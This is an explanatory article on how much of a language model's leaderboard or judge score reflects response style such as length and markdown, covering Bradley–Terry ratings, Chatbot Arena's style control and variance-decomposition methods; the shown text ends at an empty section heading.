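# How much of a language model's benchmark score comes from response style

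## Benchmark scores and response style

A language model benchmark is a set of prompts and a rule for scoring a model's responses. Developers and buyers use the scores to rank models, usually assuming that a higher score means a more capable model. But a score can also depend on the length, layout and tone of the responses, because people and programs score the whole response and not only its content.

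One model answers the prompt "Why does bread go stale faster in the fridge?" in 19 words: "Starch recrystallizes faster at fridge temperature, and that firms the crumb. Keep bread at room temperature or freeze it." Another model gives the same reason and advice in 120 words, with two headers, key terms in bold, the advice in bullet points, a cheerful opening line and a closing line that repeats the reason. The extra words add no information. Suppose the long answer scores 8 out of 10 and the short one 6.

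Both answers give the correct reason, so the two points can't reflect a difference in knowledge about bread. They might reflect how easy the answer is to read, which some tests should count, or only the evaluator's preference for bold type. A reader can judge this for a single pair of answers by looking at them. But a leaderboard pools thousands or millions of comparisons in which the answers differ in both content and style, and nobody can separate the two by eye.

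### Three ways to score a response

The cheapest way to score a response is to check it against a known answer. For a multiple-choice question, a program compares the chosen letter with an answer key; for a programming task, it runs the model's code on test cases. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives as examples MMLU (exam questions across many academic subjects), GSM-8K (grade-school math problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). Layout can affect these scores a little, because the program must first find the answer in the response. The larger drawback is that this method can't cover tasks with no answer key, such as writing a wedding toast. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, notes that multiple-choice questions are easy to score but rarely resemble real use, while free-text responses are more realistic but cost more to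 evaluate.

Researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares other models' responses, to score answers to open-ended prompts. The judge receives each response with instructions for assessing it. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes four formats: the judge can give a number on a scale such as 1 to 10, answer a yes/no question about the response, pick the better of two responses, or choose among several options. Some comparisons allow a tie, and some split ties into "both good" and "both bad". The wording of the instructions matters a lot. One prompt reproduced in the survey tells the judge to rate "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of details". Because level of detail is one of the criteria, even an unbiased judge following this prompt has some reason to favor a longer answer.

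The remaining option is to ask people. The best-known example is Arena, which Chiang and colleagues describe under its earlier name, Chatbot Arena. A visitor to the site types any prompt, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor then votes for one of them, or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes from people who already know the names don't count toward the rankings. A person's or judge's choice between two responses to the same prompt is called a pairwise vote. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over grades because a large crowd is difficult to hold to one grading standard. But nobody tells the voters what "better" means. One visitor may check every fact in the bread answer while another skims both versions and picks the one that looks more thorough, and the two votes count equally.

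### From votes to leaderboard points

A pile of pairwise votes isn't yet a ranking, since each model has met different opponents a different number of times. The standard way to get a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every language model a single number, its strength, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B)

where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal strengths give a probability of 0.5. If A's strength is 0.58 above B's, then e^(−0.58) is about 0.56, and A should win 1/1.56, or about 64%, of their meetings. In practice the calculation runs the other way: the votes are known and the strengths are not, so a program searches for the set of strengths that makes the observed votes most probable. This is a logistic regression. LMSYS (2023), the research group that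 launched Chatbot Arena, counts a tie as half a win and half a loss.

Only differences between strengths are meaningful, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves every predicted probability unchanged. Leaderboards therefore rescale the strengths to resemble the Elo ratings used in chess. The usual conversion multiplies a strength by 400/ln 10, which is about 174, and adds a constant. A gap of 0.58 in strength becomes about 100 points, and a gap of 400 points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1. The constant is arbitrary. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), which fits the same model to verdicts from people and from LLM judges, adds 1500. Arena adds 1000 and, in a post on extensions of the model, calls its rescaling "purely cosmetic".

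What a Bradley–Terry strength measures depends on what decides a win. In *ArtifactArena* (Tiwary, Mayo and colleagues, 2026), language models design robots that try to push each other off a platform in a physics simulation, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns the results into ratings. A charming description of the robot doesn't raise its rating. When people or LLM judges decide the wins, the same fit produces a strength that reflects everything that influenced their votes.

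Suppose two models always give answers with identical content, as in the bread example, and voters pick the long, formatted version 64% of the time. The fit puts the models 100 points apart. There is only one number per model, so the voters' preference for formatting has nowhere else to go. (Analysts can give it somewhere to go by adding measurements of style to the regression, which is known as style control.)

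A gap of 100 points is very large on current leaderboards. Arena (2026) listed the top two models on its text leaderboard at 1,527 and 1,520 points on November 22, 2026. A 7-point lead means an expected win rate of 51%. The leader was 34 points ahead of the fifteenth-place model, which means an expected win rate of about 55%. When models are this close, a ten-point gain can reorder the top of the table, whether it comes from better reasoning or from bullet points.

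### Where style ends and content begins

Response style is how an answer is presented, as distinct from what it asserts. It includes length, tone, emojis, register (how formal or casual the wording is) and markdown, the markup that chat interfaces display as headers, bold type and lists. To include style in a calculation, analysts need style features, which are measured aspects of style. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang use four: the length of the answer in tokens (chunks of text about the size of a short word), and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. Arena later added emojis and sentiment (how positive or negative the wording sounds).

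Analysts probably favor these features largely because a program can count most of them. It's much harder to measure condescension, or whether the steps of an argument come in a sensible order. But a count can reflect content as well as style. This is especially true of length, because every fact takes tokens to state. If the long bread answer had added that toasting partly reverses the staling, the extra sentence would have raised the token count and given the reader new information.

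Even with perfect measurements, some cases would remain difficult, such as worked explanations. Asked for the original price of a shirt that costs $40 after a 20% discount, one model replies "$50" and another writes out that $40 is 80% of the original price, divides 40 by 0.8 and arrives at $50. If the test measures only whether the sum is right, the extra lines are presentation and both answers deserve full marks. On a test of tutoring, "$50" is a poor answer because it leaves out most of what a pupil needs. Writing out the steps can also help a model reach the right result. Li and colleagues give this as an example of something that could raise both length and quality, in which case a comparison of existing votes may wrongly credit the improvement to length alone.

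Whether a hedge counts as style or substance depends on the question and on how the model uses hedges. "The rash is an allergic reaction" and "The rash is probably an allergic reaction" differ by one word but make different claims. If the rash turns out to be an infection, the first sentence was false, while the second may have been a fair reading of the evidence. In a test of medical advice, the hedge is therefore content, and possibly the most important content in the answer. In a geography quiz, "Canberra" and "probably Canberra" should get the same mark. If a model opens every answer with "I could be wrong, but", the hedge carries no information, because it doesn't help the reader tell the model's uncertain answers from its reliable ones.

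No list of features can settle these cases. Somebody has to say what the test is for.

### The vocabulary of validity

Psychologists ran into the same problem with exams and questionnaires long before there were language models, and benchmark researchers have borrowed their terms.

The variance of a set of scores is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Three models with scores of 60, 70 and 80 have a variance of about 67; if all three scored 70, it would be zero. When researchers attribute a percentage of the variance to style, they are explaining the differences between scores, not how high the scores are. Style could account for most of the variance among models that all answer nearly every question correctly.

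A construct is a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, cannot be measured directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to abilities such as mathematical reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which a benchmark score can justifiably be interpreted as a measure of the ability the benchmark is named after.

Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores that comes from something other than the ability a test is meant to measure. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a framework for psychological research on language models, gives the example of an experimenter who compares a model's responses across cultures using prompts that also differ in length, so the differences in output may reflect verbosity.

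Whether the two extra points in the bread example are construct-irrelevant depends on what the test is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure knowledge of food science, they are. Arena's text leaderboard is headed "Which model is the best at everyday chat?", and a clear layout is plausibly part of being good at that, so at least some of the two points may belong in the score, though how much is disputed. Variance due to style and construct-irrelevant variance are therefore different quantities. Treating a measurement of the first as a measurement of the second requires an argument about the purpose of the test, which the votes alone can't supply.

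### From GPT-4 grading to current leaderboards

By 2023, chatbots handled open-ended requests well enough that answer keys no longer covered much of what people used them for. LMSYS used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to grade its own chatbot, Vicuna, against others. In May, the group opened Chatbot Arena with nine models and about 4,700 votes. The launch post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), says the group chose to have users judge answers because it is hard to write a program that can judge open-ended ones. It compares the available evaluators: a program for academic test suites, GPT-4 for Vicuna, and users for the new site. By June, the Arena team's leaderboard included all three kinds of scoring, listing ratings from votes next to MMLU results and scores on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations that GPT-4 graded.

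The early ratings used the Elo method from chess, which updates a player's rating after each game and gives recent games more weight. LMSYS switched to the Bradley–Terry model in December 2023, reasoning that most language models, unlike chess players, don't change between games. The switch made the ratings more stable but didn't correct for style, because a consistent preference for long answers still raises the ratings of models that write them.

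By the summer of 2024, some of the rankings looked odd to people who used the models every day. Li and colleagues opened their August 2024 post with questions they had been hearing about why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high and Claude so low. They asked readers to imagine one model that gives correct but terse answers and another that is weaker on substance but writes long, flowery, well-formatted ones. A single score can't show how the two differ. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) examined the same concern in benchmarks with LLM judges, asking whether a judge's preferences correspond to progress on more concrete measures.

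Arena has kept revising its calculations since. In August 2025 it went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model for its leaderboard of search tools because response style had different effects there than in ordinary chat, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025). In May 2026 the company corrected for two advantages unrelated to style in a new type of vote, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). One favored the answer on the left, and the other favored models from the same organization as the model that wrote the preceding turns of the conversation.

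Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) records two further additions in July 2026. One is a ranking that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference. The other, AutoEvals, ranks models using reward models, which are trained on millions of Arena votes to predict which response people will prefer. Because these automated judges learn from human votes, a reward model that predicts the votes well will probably favor bold type if the voters did.

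## Choosing which share to report

A style share is the fraction of the variance in scores that a stated method assigns to style. (Some studies instead divide up the gap between two groups' average scores, which takes a different calculation.) Analysts have to state their method because two of them can correctly report shares of 11% and 57% from the same scores if they are answering different questions.

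The share of a benchmark score attributed to style depends on whether the analyst chooses to explain differences between single votes, between responses or between model averages. It also depends on which models and prompts are in the data, which features count as style, and how the analyst separates the effects of style and ability when better models also write in a style that evaluators like.

### Votes, responses or model averages

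Suppose a response's score is the sum of three independent parts. The model's ability has variance 4 across models, its usual style has variance 1, and everything that changes from one response to the next, such as luck and how well the prompt suits the model, has variance 45. Style then accounts for 1/50, or 2%, of the variance among single responses.

Averaging each model's scores over 100 prompts reduces the remaining variance from 45 to 0.45. It doesn't reduce the variance from ability and usual style, because these stay the same across a model's prompts. Style then accounts for 1/5.45, or 18%, of the variance among model averages. A change of style still changes a single response's score by as much as before.

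Something similar happens with real scores. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), LLM judges graded responses from 0 to 5, using prompts from three benchmarks of open-ended requests, MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score was 0.21 to 0.25, so a straight-line fit on length explained about 4–6% of the variance in scores (the correlation squared). Between models, length explained 13–17%. Someone could honestly quote either range as the share due to length.

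Averaging can also make style's share smaller. If a model writes long answers to some prompts and short answers to others, these differences in length mostly cancel in its average, even if they determine many individual votes. Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings also pool votes, so a share of rating variance isn't comparable with a share of vote variance.

The model average is the right unit for a question about a leaderboard, because a leaderboard ranks models. But a million votes on 100 models then provide only 100 data points. Anand's main data cover 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations), and the uncertainty in the estimated variance between systems was larger than the estimate itself.

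### Which models and which prompts

If ability and style are independent across a broad set of models, with variances of 4 and 1, style's share of the total variance is 1/5, or 20%. In a subset of closely matched models, whose abilities have a variance of 0.25 but whose styles differ as much as before, style's share is 1/1.25, or 80%. The judge still rewards a bullet point by the same amount, but style's share quadruples because ability varies less.

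A style share therefore depends as much on the models tested as on the benchmark. A figure of 20% from a test that mixes 2023 chatbots with current models is very weak evidence about the share at the top of Arena's text leaderboard, where the models are closely matched.

Anand measured how much of the variance in judge scores lay between systems, first for all systems and then for ten frontier models only. One of the four prompt sets is Anand's own and contains prompts on which models' scores differed widely in a trial run.

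| Prompt set | All systems | Ten frontier models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anand's screened prompts | 16.6% | 1.9% |
| MT-Bench | 4.5% | 2.8% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Arena-Hard | 19.2% | 15.7% |

With frontier models only, differences between systems made up 1.9–4.2% of the variance on three of the four prompt sets. This share fell steeply on the screened prompts and modestly on MT-Bench, but didn't fall on AlpacaEval 2, where it was already low. These results support half of the argument above, that differences between closely matched models account for little of the variance on most of these prompt sets. They don't establish that style's share rises among such models, since frontier models may have converged in style as well as in ability.

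The style share may also depend on whether the analyst treats each prompt configuration of a model as a separate competitor or averages them. On MT-Bench, 55.7% of the variance between Anand's systems came from different prompt configurations of the same model, and a configuration can easily change how a model writes.

Style's share of the score depends on the prompts, because some leave little room for style. In Anand's screened set, which includes prompts that dictate a format or length, the correlation between length and score was −0.004. Other sources of variance also depend on the task. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) found that the choice of LLM judge accounted for 43.8% of score variance on summarization and 0.6% on translation. The pooled figure was 8.7%, which describes neither task well.

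### Which features count as style

Style features overlap, so the credit that any one of them gets depends on which others are in the calculation. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examines votes from Compar:IA, a French site where people compare models' answers. With only formatting features in the regression, the estimated association between bold type and winning was +20.4%. It fell to +11.0% once length and features of the wording entered, because longer answers tend to contain more markdown. (These are regression coefficients and not shares of variance, but shares have the same problem.)

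The list of features can also include things that aren't style. In *DSArena* (2026), people compare the work of AI agents on data analysis tasks. Voters seemed to prefer longer prose, but most of that preference disappeared when the analysis accounted for the number of figures and tables. A chart in a report on sales data may be the clearest statement of the finding or it may be decoration, and counting charts doesn't distinguish the two. An analyst who treats all charts as style will report a larger style share than one who treats them as content.

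Adding features never lowers the share of variance explained in the data used for the fit, even if the features are worthless. With 42 models, twenty columns of random numbers would explain an average of 20/41, or about 49%, of the variance between model averages. Any share based on many features and few models needs to be checked on models left out of the fit.

Errors in the list of style features can make style's share too low or too high. If an analyst leaves out condescension because no program can measure it, its effect is counted as ability. Including token count causes the opposite error. Stating more facts takes more tokens, so some of the effect of those facts is counted as style.

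### Dividing what style and ability have in common

The examples so far assumed that style and ability are independent. They probably aren't, since a company that trains a capable model can also afford to train it to write clearly. Suppose that a model's score is simply ability plus style, with variances of 4 and 1, and that the two have a covariance of 1 (a correlation of 0.5). The variance of a sum includes twice the covariance, so the total is

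4 + 1 + 2 × 1 = 7

The 2 in the middle exists only because good models tend to have well-liked styles, and there is no single correct way to divide it. Groemping (2015) notes that most regression models aren't designed to rank predictors by importance, so statisticians have proposed many measures. Four simple rules illustrate the problem.

Under the strictest rule, style's share includes only the variance in style that ability can't predict. Style is 1/4 point higher on average for each extra point of ability, so ability predicts (1/4)² × 4 = 0.25 of the style variance. The other 0.75 is unique to style, which makes its share 0.75/7, or 10.7%.

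The rule most favorable to style enters it first and credits it with all the variance it can explain. A model that gains one extra point from style also has, on average, one extra point of ability, so its score is on average two points higher. Style alone explains 2² × 1 = 4 of the 7 units of variance, or 57.1%, leaving 3 units for ability.

A third option is to split the covariance term of 2 evenly. Style gets its own variance plus half of that term, for a share of 2/7, or 28.6%, and ability gets 5/7.

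The Shapley rule, which comes from game theory, averages a predictor's contribution over all the orders in which the predictors can be entered. *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation* (2025) treats it as equivalent to general dominance, which it calls one of the most plausible measures. Here there are only two orders. Style contributes 4 if it enters first and 0.75 if it enters second, so its share is the average, 2.375, or 33.9%.

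| Rule | Style's share | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unique part only | 10.7% | How much of the variance would remain if all the models had equal ability? |
| Covariance split evenly | 28.6% | When one model outscores another, what fraction of the gap comes from style on average? |
| Shapley average | 33.9% | How should credit be divided if neither predictor has a claim to go first? |
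| Style first | 57.1% | How much of the variance could someone predict from style alone? |

The even split estimates how much of the score gap between two models comes from style, which is often what leaderboard readers want to know. If one of these models outscores another by 7 points, the best linear estimate is that 2 of the points come from style and 5 from ability. The Shapley average is harder to interpret because it is a compromise between two answers and doesn't describe any particular comparison. Its total for style can also change depending on whether length and headers are entered as separate predictors or as one block.

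If every model switched to the same style without any change in ability, the variance would fall from 7 to 4, a drop of 43%. None of the numbers above measures this drop, which includes the whole covariance term because style would no longer add to the lead of the more able models.

The gap between the rules is even larger for a real set of student essays. In *Content vs. Form*, Kunievsky and Pertusi (2026) analyzed 20,759 essays by American students, which people had scored from 1 to 6. They predicted the scores from a large set of style measures, from embeddings (lists of numbers that represent what a text means), and from both together. For students from wealthier backgrounds, style alone explained 75% of the variance, content alone 66%, and both together 76%. Style's share is therefore 75% if it enters first and about 10% if it is credited only with what content can't explain. Under the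 same two rules, content's share is 66% or about 1%.

The style measures explained nearly everything that the content measure explained, so the 1% does not show that graders ignored what the students wrote. Kunievsky and Pertusi point out that embeddings also pick up features of style and that complex arguments often need longer sentences. Their style measures include word count, which raises the overlap further.

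Anyone who reports a style share for a leaderboard should probably give both the unique part and the style-first figure. The choice of rule hardly matters if the two are close. But if they are 10% and 75%, we can't tell from the data how much style contributes, and reporting only their average of 43% would hide that.

### Varying style on purpose

The overlap exists because each model answers in its own style. An experimenter can remove it by presenting every model's answers in every style. In this crossed design, several models answer the same prompts, a rewriter turns each answer into several style versions with the same content, and every judge scores every version more than once. With 20 models, 50 prompts, 4 judges, 3 style versions and 2 runs, that makes 24,000 scores.

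Researchers usually analyze such data with generalizability theory, a method from educational testing. It calls the conditions that vary (prompts, judges, runs) facets and estimates a variance component for each facet and each combination. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using the theory for LLM ratings, describes two stages. A G-study estimates the components, and a D-study uses them to predict how dependable scores would be with more prompts, judges or runs. The components that matter most here are:

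- **Model:** how far models' averages differ over all prompts, judges and styles.
- **Style:** how far the average score differs between style versions. If the version with headers gains 0.4 points for every model, the gain shows up here.
- **Model by style:** how far that gain differs between models.
- **Judge by style:** how far it differs between judges.
- **Model by judge:** how far judges disagree about which models are better.
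- **Noise:** how far scores of the same text by the same judge differ between runs.

In a balanced crossed design, style and model have no covariance, so the four rules from the previous example agree. But the result depends on which styles the experimenter chose. Replacing a mildly formatted version with one full of emojis, for example, may double the style component. To learn how much style contributes to an actual leaderboard, an analyst still has to combine the measured effects with the styles that models use in their unedited answers.

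A large style component also needn't change a ranking. If every model uses headers and gains the same 0.4 points from them, the gain cancels when the models are compared. Judges' overall severity, which *CyclicJudge* (2026) estimates as a separate variance component, cancels too when the same judges score every response. Severity is a problem when comparing scores from different judges.

#### Separating style from noise

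If a judge gives the plain version of an answer a 6 and the formatted version a 7, the difference may be noise in the judge's scoring. Scoring identical text repeatedly shows how large that noise is. Suppose a judge scores each style version of an answer three times, the scores of identical text have a variance of 0.6, and the versions' three-run averages have a variance of 0.5. Noise accounts for 0.6/3 = 0.2 of that 0.5, which leaves 0.3 for differences between versions. One run per version would not provide the noise estimate needed for this subtraction.

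Even the 0.3 may not all come from style. Two rewrites that aim for the same style will still use different words, and a judge may prefer one of them. The experimenter needs either several rewrites per style or a plain paraphrase as a control.

Each repeated score has to come from a new call to the judge. Anand's first attempt used a service that stored earlier responses and returned stored copies for 99.8% of the repeated scores. As a result, the noise component was zero, which would have made the judges look perfectly consistent.

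*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two LLM judges score answers to 29 questions 50 times each and attributed 44.7% of the variance to noise. The other 55.3%, which lay between questions, includes the effect of any stable preference for a style. Repeated scoring can't separate that effect from quality, because a judge that scores bold type higher will do so on all 50 runs. The paper therefore goes too far in describing the whole 55.3% as genuine differences in quality.

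#### Why more prompts don't settle disagreements between judges

If a judge adds 0.3 points to any answer with bullet points, a model that always uses them will average 0.3 points too high, whether it is tested on ten prompts or ten thousand. Adding prompts gives a more precise estimate of how this judge scores the model, but no information about how other judges would score it.

Anand puts this into a formula. For n_p prompts, n_j judges and n_r runs, the error variance in a comparison of models is

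(model by prompt)/n_p + (model by judge)/n_j + (model by prompt by judge)/(n_p n_j) + noise/(n_p n_j n_r)

where each name in words stands for a variance component. Only the model-by-judge term has no n_p underneath it. With a single judge and unlimited prompts, reliability (the fraction of the variance in models' average scores that isn't error) can't rise above

model / (model + model by judge)

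On MT-Bench prompts, this ceiling was 0.600 with a panel of nine judges, one of which Anand included because it was weak. The disagreement between judges was therefore two-thirds as large as the differences between models. With the six current-generation judges, the ceiling rose to 0.798. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, three judges' scores differed from one another two to four times as much as each judge's own scores varied over ten runs, so their disagreement wasn't just noise.

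The form of the question matters even more than the choice of judges. When Anand asked judges to pick the better of two responses, the ceiling was 0.986. That estimate is based on only 11 systems, but even the low end of its uncertainty range, 0.934, is higher than what the same kind of judge panel achieved when grading responses on MT-Bench. Pairwise comparison also introduced a bias of its own, because a response won 8.6 percentage points more often when it came first.

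Judges can agree closely and still be influenced by style. If every judge adds the same 0.3 points for bullet points, the bonus causes no disagreement and goes into the model component, which the formula treats as the true signal. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* demonstrates this with simulated ratings in which part of the apparent signal is response length, and the reliability calculations don't reveal it. Adding judges doesn't remove a preference that all of them share. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains more generally that data can't yield a separate component for something the design never varied.

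### What published designs vary

*DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) carefully decomposes the variance in benchmark scores but does not include style as a component. It tested seven open-weight models on 15 benchmarks in up to 63 languages. On tests of language understanding, the model's identity accounted for 66.7% of the variance, and models doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks accounted for a further 13.6%. On reasoning tests, the model's identity accounted for only 12.7%, and the model-by-benchmark component was 46.3%. A model that was good at one kind of reasoning test was often not the best at another, so an average over the tests hides large differences between them.

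The 66.7% and 12.7% figures may both reflect response style as well as ability. Style can affect these scores less because the benchmarks have answer keys. But if a model regularly lost points because of its layout, that loss would count toward the model component, or toward the model-by-benchmark component if it happened only on some benchmarks. Both percentages also exclude differences in average difficulty between benchmarks, which the analysis handles separately.

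Other studies vary the judge. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) combined ten judge models with three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales, and used all 120 combinations to rate the same sentences for sentiment and toxicity. They conclude that the judge model is the dominant source of variance, but they report average shifts rather than variance components, and not every shift supports that conclusion. Changing the scale moved a judge's average bias by 0.13 points on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 0.11 for changing the model and 0.10 for changing the prompt. Much of the effect of changing the scale came from the one that ran from −3 to 3, which led judges to overrate toxicity. The model mattered more for the direction of the bias, which reversed in 83% of comparisons when the model changed.

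Those sentences stayed the same throughout, so the experiment can't measure how judges respond to style. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of LLM essay scoring, has the same limitation because its crossed design varies the judges, repeated runs and model versions, but not the style of the essays.

At least one published crossed design includes style as a factor. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) took 600 research ideas from machine learning papers and had a language model write 15 variants of each. Some variants changed only the presentation, for example by making it wordier or more confident, and others removed or damaged the substance. Six LLM judges scored the variants with three amounts of background literature. Relative to a plain paraphrase, changing the style moved the four general-purpose judges' scores by an average of 0.566 points. This average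 ignores the direction of each shift, so random variation in the judges' scores inflates it.

OpenReviewer, one of the judges, is a model trained to review papers. When it received a fixed set of background papers, style moved its scores by only 0.078 points. But it never scored the stronger version of an idea above the weaker one, apparently because it gave nearly everything the same score. Because its scores varied so little, even this small style effect could account for a large share of their variance.

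Ji and colleagues compare research ideas rather than language models, and they report score shifts rather than a share of variance. No published study appears to have crossed models, prompts, judges and style versions and reported how much of the variance between models is due to style. Such a study would need thousands of rewrites that change an answer's style but not its content, and these are harder to produce than the scores. Anand's dataset already contains about 373,000 judge calls, more than fifteen times the 24,000 scores in the design above.

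## Adding style terms to a leaderboard's regression

The operator of a leaderboard that already has many votes can estimate the effect of style without rewriting any answers, by adding measurements of style to the Bradley–Terry regression. The regression then uses the votes to estimate both how strong each model is and how much style matters. Chatbot Arena introduced this method, called style control, in August 2024. *Does style matter?*, the LMSYS post by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang that described it, calls it a first step toward separating style from substance.

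### How the regression works

For every vote, the regression needs to know how far the two answers differed in each style feature. Plain subtraction would treat 520 tokens against 500 the same as 40 against 20, although in the second case one answer is twice as long as the other. LMSYS therefore divides the difference by the total:

(A − B) / (A + B)

where A and B are the two token counts. The first pair now differs by 0.02 and the second by 0.33. The same formula applies to the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists, where it works less well because the counts are small. One header against none gives a difference of 1, and so do twelve headers against none.

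The next step divides each feature by its standard deviation across all votes, which puts the four features in a common unit. One unit of length is then a fairly typical difference in length between the two answers in a vote. The post doesn't convert this unit to tokens, but if the standard deviation were 0.3, one unit would mean that one answer was about 1.9 times as long as the other.

The style features then enter the formula next to the models' strengths:

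P(A beats B) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B + c₁ × length difference + c₂ × header difference + c₃ × bold difference + c₄ × list difference)

Each c is a style coefficient, and all models on the leaderboard share the same four. The program searches for the strengths and style coefficients that together make the observed votes most probable. The strengths now estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and amount of markdown.

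The regression can distinguish a good model from a merely long-winded one because the difference in length between two models' answers varies from prompt to prompt. If model X always wrote exactly twice as much as model Y and won 64% of the time, their votes alone would fit any division of the credit between length and ability. In real data, X writes three times as much as Y on some prompts and less than Y on others. If X wins more often when its answer is unusually long, the length coefficient goes up. The coefficient therefore comes mostly from variation within the same pair of models, and the regression then applies it to lasting differences in length between models.

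Refusals can distort the adjustment for length. A refusal ("I can't help with that") is short and usually loses, so votes on refusals raise the length coefficient. The regression then lowers the scores of every model that writes long answers, including those that never refuse. LMSYS mentions refusal-related words as a feature that analysts could add, but didn't include them in its four features.

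### Reading the coefficients

The length coefficient in the 2024 fit was 0.249, so one extra unit of length multiplies the odds of winning by e^0.249, or 1.28. Between two equally strong models, an answer one unit longer wins 56% of the time. At the usual conversion of about 174 leaderboard points per unit of strength, this advantage equals 43 points.

| Feature | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | Win rate against an equal model | Points |
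| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 0.249 | 1.28 | 56.2% | 43 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 1.03 | 50.8% | 5 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 1.02 | 50.6% | 4 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 1.02 | 50.5% | 3 |

For comparison, 34 points separated first place from fifteenth on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026. But a model would gain all 43 points only if its answers were a full unit longer than its opponents' *on average*, and average differences between models are usually smaller than differences between single answers.

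LMSYS concludes that length is the dominant style factor and markdown is secondary. The table supports this, but the markdown coefficients are small partly because length is in the same regression, as with the Compar:IA votes. When the team controlled for markdown alone, the coefficient for lists was 0.111 instead of 0.031, and those for bold and headers rose to 0.056 and 0.044. Controlling for length alone raised the length coefficient only from 0.249 to 0.267.

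A coefficient can also be near zero when voters care about formatting, because it averages their preferences over all prompts. They may like a numbered list in a recipe and dislike one in a condolence letter, and these preferences would mostly cancel out in a single coefficient for lists.

### Which models moved

Controlling for style changed the ranks of some models a lot and others hardly at all. ChatGPT-4o-latest ranked first with or without the controls. The table shows some of the larger changes and two models that moved little.

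| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April preview) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini tied for 6th place before the correction and ranked 4th, 11th and 18th after it. This partly explains why GPT-4o-mini had ranked so high, which had puzzled some users. In Arena's separate ranking for harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to a tie for 1st, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 5th to 13th.

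Controlling for markdown alone moved Claude 3 Opus eight places, while controlling for length alone moved it two, even though length has the larger coefficient. The correction for a style feature is its coefficient multiplied by how much the model's answers differ from its opponents' on that feature. Claude 3 Opus probably used much less markdown than its rivals but wrote answers only slightly shorter than average. A style feature with little effect on votes overall can therefore still change one model's rank a lot.

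A change in rank can overstate or understate the change in score. When a dozen models have nearly equal scores, a small correction can move one of them past all the rest. The 2024 ranks also allowed ties, whereas Arena now gives each model a unique rank and separately reports the range of ranks consistent with the uncertainty in its score. A fall from 6 to 18 in 2024 therefore isn't equivalent to the same fall today.

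### From coefficients to a style share

The 2024 post reports coefficients and ranks, but not how much of the variance between models is due to style. Someone with the votes could calculate this. For each model, they would find the average difference between its answers and its opponents' answers in each feature, multiply these averages by the coefficients, and add up the results to get the model's style contribution. They would then add that contribution to the model's controlled strength and calculate how much of the variance in the totals comes from style.

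Suppose a leaderboard has four models, and Model B's answers are about 0.8 units longer than its opponents' but otherwise similar in style. Multiplying 0.8 by the length coefficient, 0.249, gives Model B a style contribution of about 0.2.

| Model | Ability | Style contribution | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| D | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.9 |

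"Ability" here means the controlled strength, which also includes every aspect of style that the four features miss. All three columns average zero, so each variance is just the average of the squares. Ability has a variance of 0.165 and style 0.035. Their covariance, the average of ability times style, is 0.0525, because the weakest model also has the least popular style. The total variance is

0.165 + 0.035 + 2 × 0.0525 = 0.305

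Splitting the covariance evenly gives style (0.035 + 0.0525)/0.305, or 28.7%, of the score variance. Under the other rules, style's share could be as low as 6.0%, if it includes only the variance that ability can't predict, or as high as 71.7%, if it includes all the variance that style alone can predict.

The 28.7% share describes the table as a whole, and the effect of style on individual gaps varies. Style accounts for 0.3 of A's 1.4 lead over D, or 21%. Style favors B over A, so at equal style A's lead over B would grow from 0.1 to 0.3. Subtracting 28.7% from every gap would shrink that lead instead of tripling it.

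Differences of the form (A − B)/(A + B) aren't additive, which complicates the first step. If three models write 100, 200 and 400 tokens, neighboring models differ by 0.33, but the first and third differ by 0.6 rather than 0.67. A model's average difference therefore depends on which opponents it was compared with. The simplest remedy is to compare every model with the same mix of opponents before calculating the contributions.

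### Why subtracting two leaderboards doesn't work exactly

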